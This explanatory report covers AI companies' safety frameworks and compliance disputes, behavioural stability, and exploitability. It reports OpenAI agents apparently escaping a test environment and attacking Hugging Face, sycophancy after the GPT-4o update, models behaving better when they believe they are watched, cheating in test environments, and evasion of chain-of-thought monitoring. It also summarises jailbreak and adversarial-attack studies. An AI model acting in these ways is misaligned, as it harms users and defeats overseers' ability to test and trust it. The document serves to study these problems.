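If the law holds companies to their own promises, the quality of those promises matters. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI assessed the frameworks that twelve companies published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. They scored each against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

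The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the group's best practice on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest in risk governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. Companies have the least excuse here, because they can copy arrangements that banks and airlines have used for years. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Methods for analysing AI risks are harder to borrow from other industries, and even the imaginary best company scored only 39% on risk analysis.

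The findings on wording may matter more than the scores to anyone trying to establish a breach. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including a pause in development. If a company promises to pause "as appropriate", it is hard to see what conduct would break the promise. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues also found that some revisions had weakened earlier commitments without clear justification.

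An 18% score measures a company's written commitments, and the company may do more or less in practice than it has written down. The researchers also accept that their scoring involves judgement and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The criteria are demanding and come from a framework led by Siméon Campos, who is also an author of the study, so a different group might have chosen others. But a promise too vague for outsiders to check is a poor basis for a law that punishes broken promises, even if the company acts conscientiously in private.

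### The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI

According to Forlini, the Midas Project publicly alleged in September 2026 that OpenAI had violated the new law, SB 53, at least three times that year. The Midas Project says OpenAI's May framework required the company to assess each new model in four risk categories and assign it a tier from one to three in each. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards for these models had no sections for the four categories and did not mention the tiers.

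OpenAI did publish assessments of GPT-5.6 and Astra under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and gave Astra the highest rating, "critical", for cyberattacks. But the Midas Project says the framework includes no assessment of loss of control. The alleged omission therefore concerns a danger that OpenAI itself had recently been warning about.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance with SB 53. It said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the newer document explains how its practices align with specific regulations. If so, assessments under the Preparedness Framework may satisfy much of what the newer framework describes. This argument is weakest for loss of control, where the Midas Project says there is no older assessment to rely on.

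The framework's wording offers some support to each side. OpenAI writes that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", the sort of discretionary phrase that Stelling and colleagues criticise. For harmful manipulation, the framework has no table of tiers and OpenAI calls its approach exploratory, so it is difficult to see what tier the company could have assigned. But the framework does set out three tiers for loss of control, although OpenAI calls most of that scheme exploratory too. OpenAI also writes, without the qualifying phrase, that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk.

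OpenAI might have assigned tiers internally and left them out of the system cards, which would raise a question about its reporting duties. Or it might never have assigned them, which would raise a question about whether it followed its own process for assessing risk. The system cards don't show which happened. Even with all the facts, the legal answer might be unclear, since Stelling and colleagues note that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation of a developer's framework.

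Better test results would not resolve the dispute. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI reports that the model is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. It also reports that Astra is much less likely to take destructive actions such as unauthorised transactions. Even if these results are accurate, OpenAI could still have failed to carry out or publish an assessment it had promised, and poor results would not show that the Midas Project is right about the law. Resistance to prompt injection belongs under exploitability, but the same reasoning applies to any measure of performance.

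This was the group's second such complaint of the year. In February it accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. A representative of the California Attorney General told Fortune at the time that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but did not announce an investigation.

The state has since acted against OpenAI, but on different grounds. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a demand for information about cybersecurity incidents, part of an inquiry that began after OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued. The caption of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws,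 not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, which resembles the Midas Project's theme, but it mainly concerns the safety of OpenAI's testing and the accuracy of its public statements about that testing.

OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The company also says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* noted after the filing that no court had ruled on whether OpenAI violated California law. The lawsuit is therefore not a finding against OpenAI or official support for the claim about missing risk tiers.

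Astra shows that a developer can publish extensive test results without making clear whether it complied with its own framework. Astra is therefore not a proven example of a robust but non-compliant system.

### When a missing document matters

Some compliance breaches are only formal. A missing risk tier does not itself cause a cyberattack, and filling in forms leaves a company less time to make its models safer. But a breach is purely formal only if the company did the work, the people who needed the result had it, and outsiders can find the same information elsewhere.

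The cyberattack category in the Astra case looks close to this. OpenAI's top tier for cyber risk covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or carry out novel attacks, with little or no human help. OpenAI had already announced that Astra was "critical" for cyberattacks under the Preparedness Framework, and Forlini explains that rating in similar terms. Customers and regulators would have learned very little from seeing "Tier 3" added to the system card.

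Loss of control is different, if the Midas Project is right that the Preparedness Framework does not assess it. The second tier for that risk describes a model that can reliably avoid detection across a variety of evaluation methods, including monitoring of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If a model had reached that tier, good results on its other safety tests would deserve less trust, because the model might be able to hide the conduct the tests were meant to detect. Without an assessment, anyone reading those results cannot tell whether the tests still work.

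A company that carries out the assessment but keeps it private leaves a smaller gap than one that never does it, because its engineers can still act on the findings by adding safeguards or delaying the release. Outsiders, however, cannot check whether the company's conclusion was reasonable, which matters most when commercial pressure favours an early launch.

OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, and the Institute for Security and Technology says that metrics for loss of control do not yet exist. A developer forced to publish a tier might therefore publish one that means little, and readers could be falsely reassured. Publishing the tests and reasoning along with the tier would be a better response to that risk than publishing nothing. No one has shown, however, that a published tier would have prevented the July attack, which began during testing and involved experimental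 models.

Records also matter after something has gone wrong. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office said that it did not know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions. OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. Whoever is right, a regulator without detailed records cannot tell whether such incidents were harmless or near-disasters, or whether the company's repairs address their common cause.

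The refund agent raises the same issue on a smaller scale. A single approval without a name is only a gap in the shop's files if the employee clearly remembers giving it, but when a thousand approvals lack names, the shop can no longer tell whether one employee has been approving refunds for friends.

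## Behavioural stability, and how a compliant system can lack it

Suppose an auditor spends a week checking the shop's refund agent and finds nothing wrong. The agent sought approval for every payment above $200, and the log has an employee's name beside each one. But the audit covered only one version of the agent for one week, and the agent may have been able to tell that someone was checking. Whether it will still follow the rules next month depends on its behavioural stability.

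### Four kinds of stability

A system is stable across identical runs if it does the same thing each time it receives the same request under the same conditions. Language models often lack this stability, partly because they choose words with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. Even at a temperature of zero, tiny differences in how the hardware does its arithmetic can change a reply.

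A system is stable over a conversation if it acts at the fortieth message as it would have at the first. Without this stability, a customer who argues for an hour might get a refund that the agent rightly declined at the start, although nothing about the order has changed. The shop could test for this by making the same request early in one conversation and late in another.

A system is stable across updates if its behaviour stays the same when its model or instructions change, except where someone intended the behaviour to change. It is stable between watched and unwatched conditions if it behaves the same way whether or not it detects a test or an observer.

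Good results on one kind of behavioural stability are weak evidence of the others. An agent that answers the same question identically all day may behave quite differently after the supplier installs a new model overnight.

A stable agent can also behave badly. An agent that rejects every valid claim for broken goods is perfectly stable, and because it always makes the same error, the shop can discover the fault with a single test. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent and robust, and estimate its own accuracy well, while pursuing goals its user never intended.

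### Outcome consistency

Rabanser and colleagues measure the first kind of stability by giving an agent each task several times and recording p, the share of attempts that succeed. They then average over all the tasks:

outcome consistency = mean of (2p − 1)²

With five runs, a task can contribute only three different scores.

| Successes in five runs | p | (2p − 1)² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 or 0 | 1 |
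| 4 or 1 | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.6 or 0.4 | 0.04 |

The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when success and failure are equally likely. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². A single failure in five attempts lowers a task's score from 1 to 0.36.

Two agents might both succeed 60% of the time on ten tasks. One always completes the same six tasks and fails the other four, so it scores 1. The other succeeds three times out of five on every task and scores 0.04. The shop could deploy the first agent and give employees the four tasks it fails, but this wouldn't work for the second agent, which might fail at any task.

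The table also shows that constant failure earns the same score as constant success, so outcome consistency, like the robustness ratio, should be reported with accuracy. A small number of runs also inflates the score. An agent that decided every case by tossing a coin should score 0, but over five runs it would average 0.2, because five tosses can never split evenly and sometimes all land the same way. A score of 0.2 from five runs could therefore come from an agent that decides at random.

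### Fifteen models over 24 months

The Princeton team presented its results at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent issues refunds and changes bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

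Each model attempted each task five times, at a temperature of zero where the provider allowed it. In further rounds, the team rewrote each instruction in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the tools and their data. It also asked agents how confident they were in their work, to measure what it calls predictability. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability.

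Reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, while accuracy rose substantially. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low for every model, although most scored near the maximum when tools failed. An agent could therefore cope well with a broken tool and still give different results on two attempts at the same task with a working one. This is the study's clearest evidence that an agent can be technically robust without being behaviourally stable.

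Agents tended to choose similar types of action from run to run but perform them in a different order. Order can matter a great deal for an agent that handles money, since checking a customer's identity after sending a payment is too late to stop the payment.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more in their approach. If so, an organisation that pays for a more accurate model may get a less repeatable one. Benchmark errors don't seem to explain the low consistency scores, because dropping the 24 faulty τ-bench tasks improved predictability and safety for almost all agents but did not reliably improve consistency.

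Rabanser and colleagues also score safety, as 1 minus the product of a violation's probability and its average severity, but they leave it out of the overall average. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would score 0.99 for safety, and averaging that score with the others would make the agent look excellent. They therefore treat a fall in the safety score as a separate, hard constraint. On τ-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

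The study is limited to two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and a language model judged the safety violations. The agents ran at a temperature of zero, which removes a major source of variation, so agents running at higher temperatures may be less consistent than those tested. The consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, the path taken and the cost of each run, which is a matter of judgement. A shop, for example, might care much less about fluctuating costs than about fluctuating refunds.

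An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, so one might expect models to become consistent as they improve, without separate work on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but argue that current models are far from it on realistic tasks. Their argument is convincing for broad assistants, but weaker for a deployer with a narrow, easy task on which a model already succeeds almost every time.

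### Refusals that change from run to run

A developer whose policy forbids helping with certain requests needs the model to refuse them every time, as well as to succeed at its tasks. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four openly available models, 20 times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The label varied across the 20 replies for between 18% and 28% of requests, depending on the model. When only the seed varied, the label changed for an average of 7.8% of requests at temperature zero and 19.4% at the highest temperature.

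Part of this variation is measurement error. The judging model sometimes gave different labels to identical text, which accounts for at least nine of the 81 changes recorded for one model at a temperature of zero. Many other changes were between refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the share of requests with a changed label fell from 24.9% to 11.4%, so about one harmful request in nine still got full compliance sometimes but not always.

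The instability was concentrated where the rules are unclear. By Larsen's threshold, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. All the models were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and Larsen accepts that larger ones may behave differently.

These results also illustrate why stability should not be used as a measure of safety. A buyer who ranked the four models by stability alone would have chosen Gemma 3 12B, the most permissive. It changed its label on the fewest requests, 18.4%, but also refused least often, in 78.5% of replies. Qwen 3 8B refused 92.5% of the time but changed its label on 27.7% of requests.

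Most safety benchmarks put each request to a model once. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the majority of the 20 replies on 92.5% of requests, so a one-shot test would have mislabelled about 66 of the 876. Unstable refusals also make a model easier to exploit, because someone who wants a forbidden answer can ask again.

A larger commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant, also gave inconsistent answers. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) asked it 401 multiple-choice questions about bias and safety. They used both the ChatGPT website and the application programming interface (API), which developers use to connect their own software to a model, each with and without web search. They asked each question three times in each of these four conditions. Depending on the condition, 6.4% to 21.2% of the questions did not get the same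 answer all three times.

Encarnación and colleagues also found that the model refused some questions in one run but answered them in another, and they argue that a guardrail is useless if a user can get past it by resubmitting the question. The reasoning is sound, but only six of their 4,812 responses were refusals, all on questions from a test of social bias. That is too few to show how well the model's guardrails block dangerous requests.

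### What a compliance check can sample

A policy usually governs everything a system does once it takes effect. The rule about refunds above $200 applies to the agent's ten-thousandth refund as much as to its first. An auditor can observe only a sample of that behaviour, taken at one time and under one configuration, and has to infer the rest.

Suppose the agent skips the approval step at random in one of every 200 large refunds. An auditor who examines 50 large refunds has a 78% chance of seeing no breach. If the shop makes 40 large refunds a day, it will have a breach about every five days despite a clean audit. The auditor would need about 600 clean cases to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 200.

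A larger sample helps with random variation, but no number of refunds examined in March can reveal what an update will do in April.

The agent in this example was never fully compliant, but the audit failed to detect this. A system can also be unstable while obeying every rule, for example if the refund agent grants the optional $10 goodwill payment to one customer and not to the next. A third possibility is that a system complies fully when audited but stops complying later, without anyone having decided that it should.

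### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A well-documented case of the last kind began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started to release an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

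The update had gone through OpenAI's usual release process. Automated tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. But some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impression against the favourable results and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

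OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had combined badly, though each had looked beneficial by itself. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. If that is right, testing each change separately would not have caught the problem, and only a sycophancy test of the finished update could have.

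By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about 24 hours.

The behaviour contradicted OpenAI's own Model Spec, a published description of how its models should act. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the document has an entire section on avoiding sycophancy. Staff followed the release process for the update, but the live model did not comply with the published policy. The case shows how a compliance finding can go out of date, because a model's behaviour can move away from a policy that has not changed. It is not a pure example of a compliant system that lacks stability, since governance compliance includes published commitments.

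Nearly all of this comes from OpenAI, which had reasons to present the episode as an honest mistake. But the account is more credible because it includes embarrassing details, such as the overruled testers. It does not measure how much sycophancy increased, so outsiders cannot judge how large a change the release process missed.

*Helpful, Harmless, and Wrong*, a commentary by petermccannstrain, argues that reviewers could not have caught the problem by counting violations, because each agreeable reply is defensible on its own. It proposes comparing overall patterns, such as how often the model agrees with users, against a baseline from before the change. The shop could do the same by tracking the share of claims its agent grants each week. That share would also change if customers sent different claims, so a better test is to run the same stored claims through the old and new versions before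 switching.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch. It also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and that it had put too little detail in its release notes. A business that relies on a supplier's model has no reason to repeat its own tests if it doesn't know the model has been updated.

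### The interface under test

Evaluators and the public often use different versions of the same product. A chat website adds instructions, filters and sometimes memory that the API leaves out, so the two are strictly different systems, just as a model becomes a different system when its scaffold changes. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a review of 113 sycophancy studies, 96% of which tested models mainly through APIs.

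To see how much this matters, Klem and Peters collected 57,000 responses from four models through both channels. The prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They looked for four behaviours: validating the user, softening criticism, accepting the user's description of events, and telling both sides of the same quarrel that they were not at fault. The table gives the share of responses that were sycophantic, with all four behaviours combined.

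| Model | API | Chat website |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

An auditor who tested the first three models through the API would have underestimated what ordinary users see. No standard correction would fix this, because DeepSeek differed in the opposite direction, telling both sides of a quarrel that they were not at fault in 82.3% of cases through the API but only 43.0% on the website.

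Klem and Peters submitted each prompt to the websites three times. For the first three behaviours, all three replies got the same label in 75.8% of cases. In 15 of 16 comparisons between website and API, however, the statistical conclusion was the same whichever of the three runs they used. Averages can thus be steady even when individual answers vary. A regulator interested in the overall rate of sycophancy could rely on such an average, but a user could not use it to predict a particular reply.

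The labels need some caution, because validation can be ordinary kindness and a forum can misjudge a quarrel. The results also apply only to the products as they were when tested. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared the API and the website over long conversations and found that which one did worse differed between two OpenAI models. GPT-4o showed nearly twice the average intensity of negative behaviours, such as reinforcing delusions, through the API as on the website. It also referred users to help 40 times as often on the website. With GPT-5 the gap was smaller, and the website did worse.

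### Conduct under observation

A more awkward problem is that a model can sometimes tell a test from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could do this better than chance but not as well as people. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that each generation of its models is better at spotting tests, often from inconsistent tool responses or obstacles that look planted. Models can recognise even simulations built from real conversations.

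Recognising a test matters for an assessment only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%. The compliance gap is the difference between how often a model obeys when it thinks it is being observed and when it thinks it is not. The paper also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' behaviour changed little when the models stated that they were in a test.

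Other researchers have found much larger differences. Ray, Srivastava and colleagues gave ten models everyday dilemmas together with a rule to follow, and told them either that their answers might be monitored or that they would not be. Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* that the models followed the rule more often when they might be monitored, by about 5 to 50 percentage points. Telling a model that nobody is watching is a more explicit cue than most real settings provide, which may help explain the size of the gap.

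A model's sensitivity to signs that it is being tested can also change from one version to the next. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed two Anthropic models in an environment that tempts them to cheat on a task. Adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, an assessor who had found that Fable 5.1 barely responded to such cues could not have assumed the same of Fable 5.2.

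A model that recognises a test may behave better in it, but *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that it might also behave worse, because actions in a simulation have no consequences. According to Infobae, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models on a test called "Respecting warnings" with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, though perhaps for a reason other than the lack of consequences.

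The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to explain this. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched tests to real cases only approximately and that six models is a small sample. But their result means an assessor cannot allow for evaluation awareness simply by marking down every good score, since some scores may be too low.

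Developers have begun to measure how common evaluation awareness is, but its effect is harder to measure. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that 43% of the audit transcripts in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored high for evaluation awareness, meaning that the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let that shape a choice. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. According to cheema, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether this made the model's conduct look better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, readers cannot tell how far to adjust the audit's conclusions.

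Comparing tests with records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, is probably the most direct way to find out, but an assessor deciding on a first release has no such records. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. That left the developer without an answer, but a confident answer from a test the model had recognised could have been worse.

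### Which variation matters

Variation is often harmless, and sometimes it is the purpose of the product. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool, which would be useless if it produced the same ideas every time. They suggest that deployers drop or reweight consistency measures that conflict with the system's purpose.

A system's wording can also vary a great deal while its conduct hardly changes. Larsen found that Qwen 2.5 7B, run five times at a temperature of zero, gave identical text for only 17.6% of requests, but the label changed for just 9.2%. Encarnación and colleagues found that the wording of output from ChatGPT's website varied more between runs than the API's, while its explanations stayed closer in meaning. A test that penalised every change of wording would fail systems that treat people the same way each time.

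An agent's conduct needs to stay consistently within its limits, but it can vary inside them. The refund agent can word its apologies differently each time, as long as it always seeks approval above $200, pays the right amount and keeps other customers' details private. Outcome consistency is a poor measure of this. An agent that respects the approval limit 99 times in 100 scores (0.98)², or about 0.96, a high score even though it makes an unapproved payment in one of every hundred large refunds. The shop should count the breaches instead.

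The $10 goodwill payment is a harder case because this standard allows the variation. If the shop thinks the variation is unfair to customers with identical complaints, it can replace the agent's discretion with a rule, such as $10 for every parcel more than three days late. An inconsistent payment would then break the rule, and a test could detect it. A shop that prefers to leave the agent some discretion will have to accept complaints from customers who find out that others were paid differently.

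## Exploitability, and how a stable system can have it

Suppose the shop removes the refund agent's discretion, so that identical messages always get identical treatment. Customers can no longer complain of unequal treatment, but the change also helps fraudsters. A message that wins a wrongful refund once will now win one every time, and whoever finds it can reuse it or sell it.

### The worst case within a budget

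Exploitability is a worst case, so for a stated budget, level of access and goal it can be written as a maximum:

exploitability = the maximum expected harm over all attacks the adversary could afford

The attacker's budget may be a number of messages, a sum of money or an amount of computing power. Access ranges from a public chat window to a full copy of the model. The goal might be money, private data or instructions for making a weapon, and a system that resists attacks with one goal may fail against attacks with another.

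An ordinary test estimates average performance, weighting each request by how often it occurs in normal use. A failure triggered by wording that appears in one in a million requests would barely change that average, but a fraudster could reuse that wording every few minutes.

Exploitability is a term from game theory that describes a player with a fixed strategy. The best response is the strategy that does best against that player. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) defines exploitability as how much the best response gains above the game's minimax value, which is the result when both sides play perfectly.

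In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the minimax value is 0. A player who always chooses rock is perfectly stable but as exploitable as the game allows, because the best response, paper, gains 1 point every round. If the player chooses rock 40% of the time and the other two 30% each, paper wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%, for an average gain of 0.1. Against an even mixture, no strategy gains anything on average.

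Nobody can calculate the best response to most real systems. Wang and colleagues note that the calculation is feasible for some small games but not for Go, which has about 10^172 possible states. Researchers instead search for a good attack, and the best one they find gives a lower bound on exploitability, because a better one may exist. A failed search is harder to interpret, since the system may be strong or the search may have been weak. The bound can rise as search methods become more efficient. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes two earlier methods as resource-intensive and proposes a faster one that requires no training.

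### Two systems with the same failure rate

Two hypothetical AI systems sometimes do something forbidden, such as paying a wrongful refund. System A fails in this way at random on 1% of attempts, whatever the request. System B always fails on a fixed 1% of requests and never on the rest. Testing each on a large random sample of requests will give a failure rate of about 1% for both.

| | System A | System B |
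|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 1% | 1% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.96 | 1 |
| Chance that 100 different requests produce at least one failure | 63% | 63% |
| Chance that one random request, sent 100 times, fails at least once | 63% | 1% |
| Expected failures in 1,000 attempts, reusing any request that works | 10 | about 901 |

If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

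1 − (1 − p)^K

An attacker who makes 100 attempts on System A has a chance of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once. Trying 100 different requests on System B gives the same chance of finding one that works. Repeating a successful request has only a 1% chance of working on System A, but it works every time on System B.

The figure of 901 is based on an attacker who keeps trying new requests until one works and then repeats it. The probability that the attacker has found a weak request by attempt t is 1 − 0.99^t, and summing these probabilities over 1,000 attempts gives about 901 successes. At $50 per wrongful refund, System A would lose $500 and System B about $45,000, even though System B has the better consistency score.

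However, System A does worse against someone who wants one particular thing and can ask for it in only one way, because that request probably never works on System B. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in real models in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They sent 100 harmful requests to Meta's Llama 2 chat models 49 times in each of 49 configurations. The average success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature, because many requests that had almost never worked gained a small chance of succeeding.

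Stability therefore helps against people who keep repeating a refused request, but makes a working attack more valuable once someone has found it. It also lets the shop reproduce a fault and block it, though this helps less if the attacker can easily find a variation that still works.

### Why real attempts are not independent

The 63% for System A is based on the assumption that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. A real attacker studies each refusal and changes the next message, which can raise the chance of success well above that of blind repetition. The shop can lower that chance, for example by suspending an account after ten rejected claims. Attempts made in one conversation also share a history, so the agent may become more or less likely to refuse as the conversation goes on.

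Requests also differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all requests succeed 2% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 1%, but a randomly chosen request sent 100 times now has about a 43% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester who knows only the one-attempt average can't tell which figure applies without making the repeated attempts.

### A superhuman Go program that loses to weak opponents

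KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it. It had learned mainly by playing against itself, and it strengthens its play by searching through possible continuations before each move. Search is measured in "visits", and they estimated that at 4,096 visits KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players.

Researchers trained adversary programs against frozen copies of KataGo. An adversary could submit any board position to KataGo's neural network and see its output, but had no access to the network's internal values. During play, the adversary could only make legal moves.

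The researchers' first adversary caused KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing prematurely, and trained a second adversary against the patched program.

The second adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and leave it undefended when it was about to be captured. It won all 1,048 games against the patched program playing without search, and 95.7% of games when that program used 4,096 visits per move. Against the unpatched program, it won more than 97% of games at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo used 10 million visits per move.

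The adversaries lose to amateur players, so they did not beat KataGo by playing better Go. Human experts learned the ring strategy and, without a computer's help, used it to beat several superhuman programs. KataGo's record against strong opponents, which is an average over normal play, did not reveal the problem.

The attack took a lot of computing power, though less than 14% of what was used to train KataGo. It also depended on KataGo's strategy staying fixed while the adversary trained. Most deployed models meet that condition for weeks or months at a time.

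### Defences against the Go attacks

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of training games from positions that resembled the attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested that defence and two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The other replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design was causing the blind spot.

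| Defence | Earlier attacks' win rate | New attacks' win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Low single digits | 81% at 512 visits; 42% at 65,536 visits (a different adversary) |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The defences worked against old attacks but not new ones. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring strategy that a human could easily handle. The 92% result came from retraining the original adversary with 8% of the computing power used for the defence. Another adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits by exploiting a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones.

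Still, the defences made attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, where the original attack had won 97% against the undefended program. Across the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. Whether the defended program is acceptable depends on how much computing power an attacker would use, so a claim about exploitability needs to specify that amount.

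Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little effort compared with finding it. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025) reports a similar result for language models in a game where attackers try to extract a secret password. A model wrote new defences, and within 10 rounds none of the attackers tested could get the password. The paper suggests that defence may be easier than attack in this game, but the attackers came from an earlier experiment and did not adapt to the new defences. KataGo's defences also looked successful before attackers adapted to them.

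### Language models under a fixed set of attacks

Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety Bench*, sent 18 language models harmful requests in six areas, including privacy violations, illegal activity and misinformation. Some of the models were released as recently as January 2026. The researchers sent the requests directly and then with five kinds of jailbreak, a way of wording or presenting a request so that a model doesn't refuse it. The table shows the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced forbidden content, for some of the models.

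| Model | Direct requests | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 11.67% | 45.33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.33% | 33.07% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.33% | 30.47% |
| Kimi K2 | 1.33% | 18.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.00% | 0.27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.00% | 0.07% |

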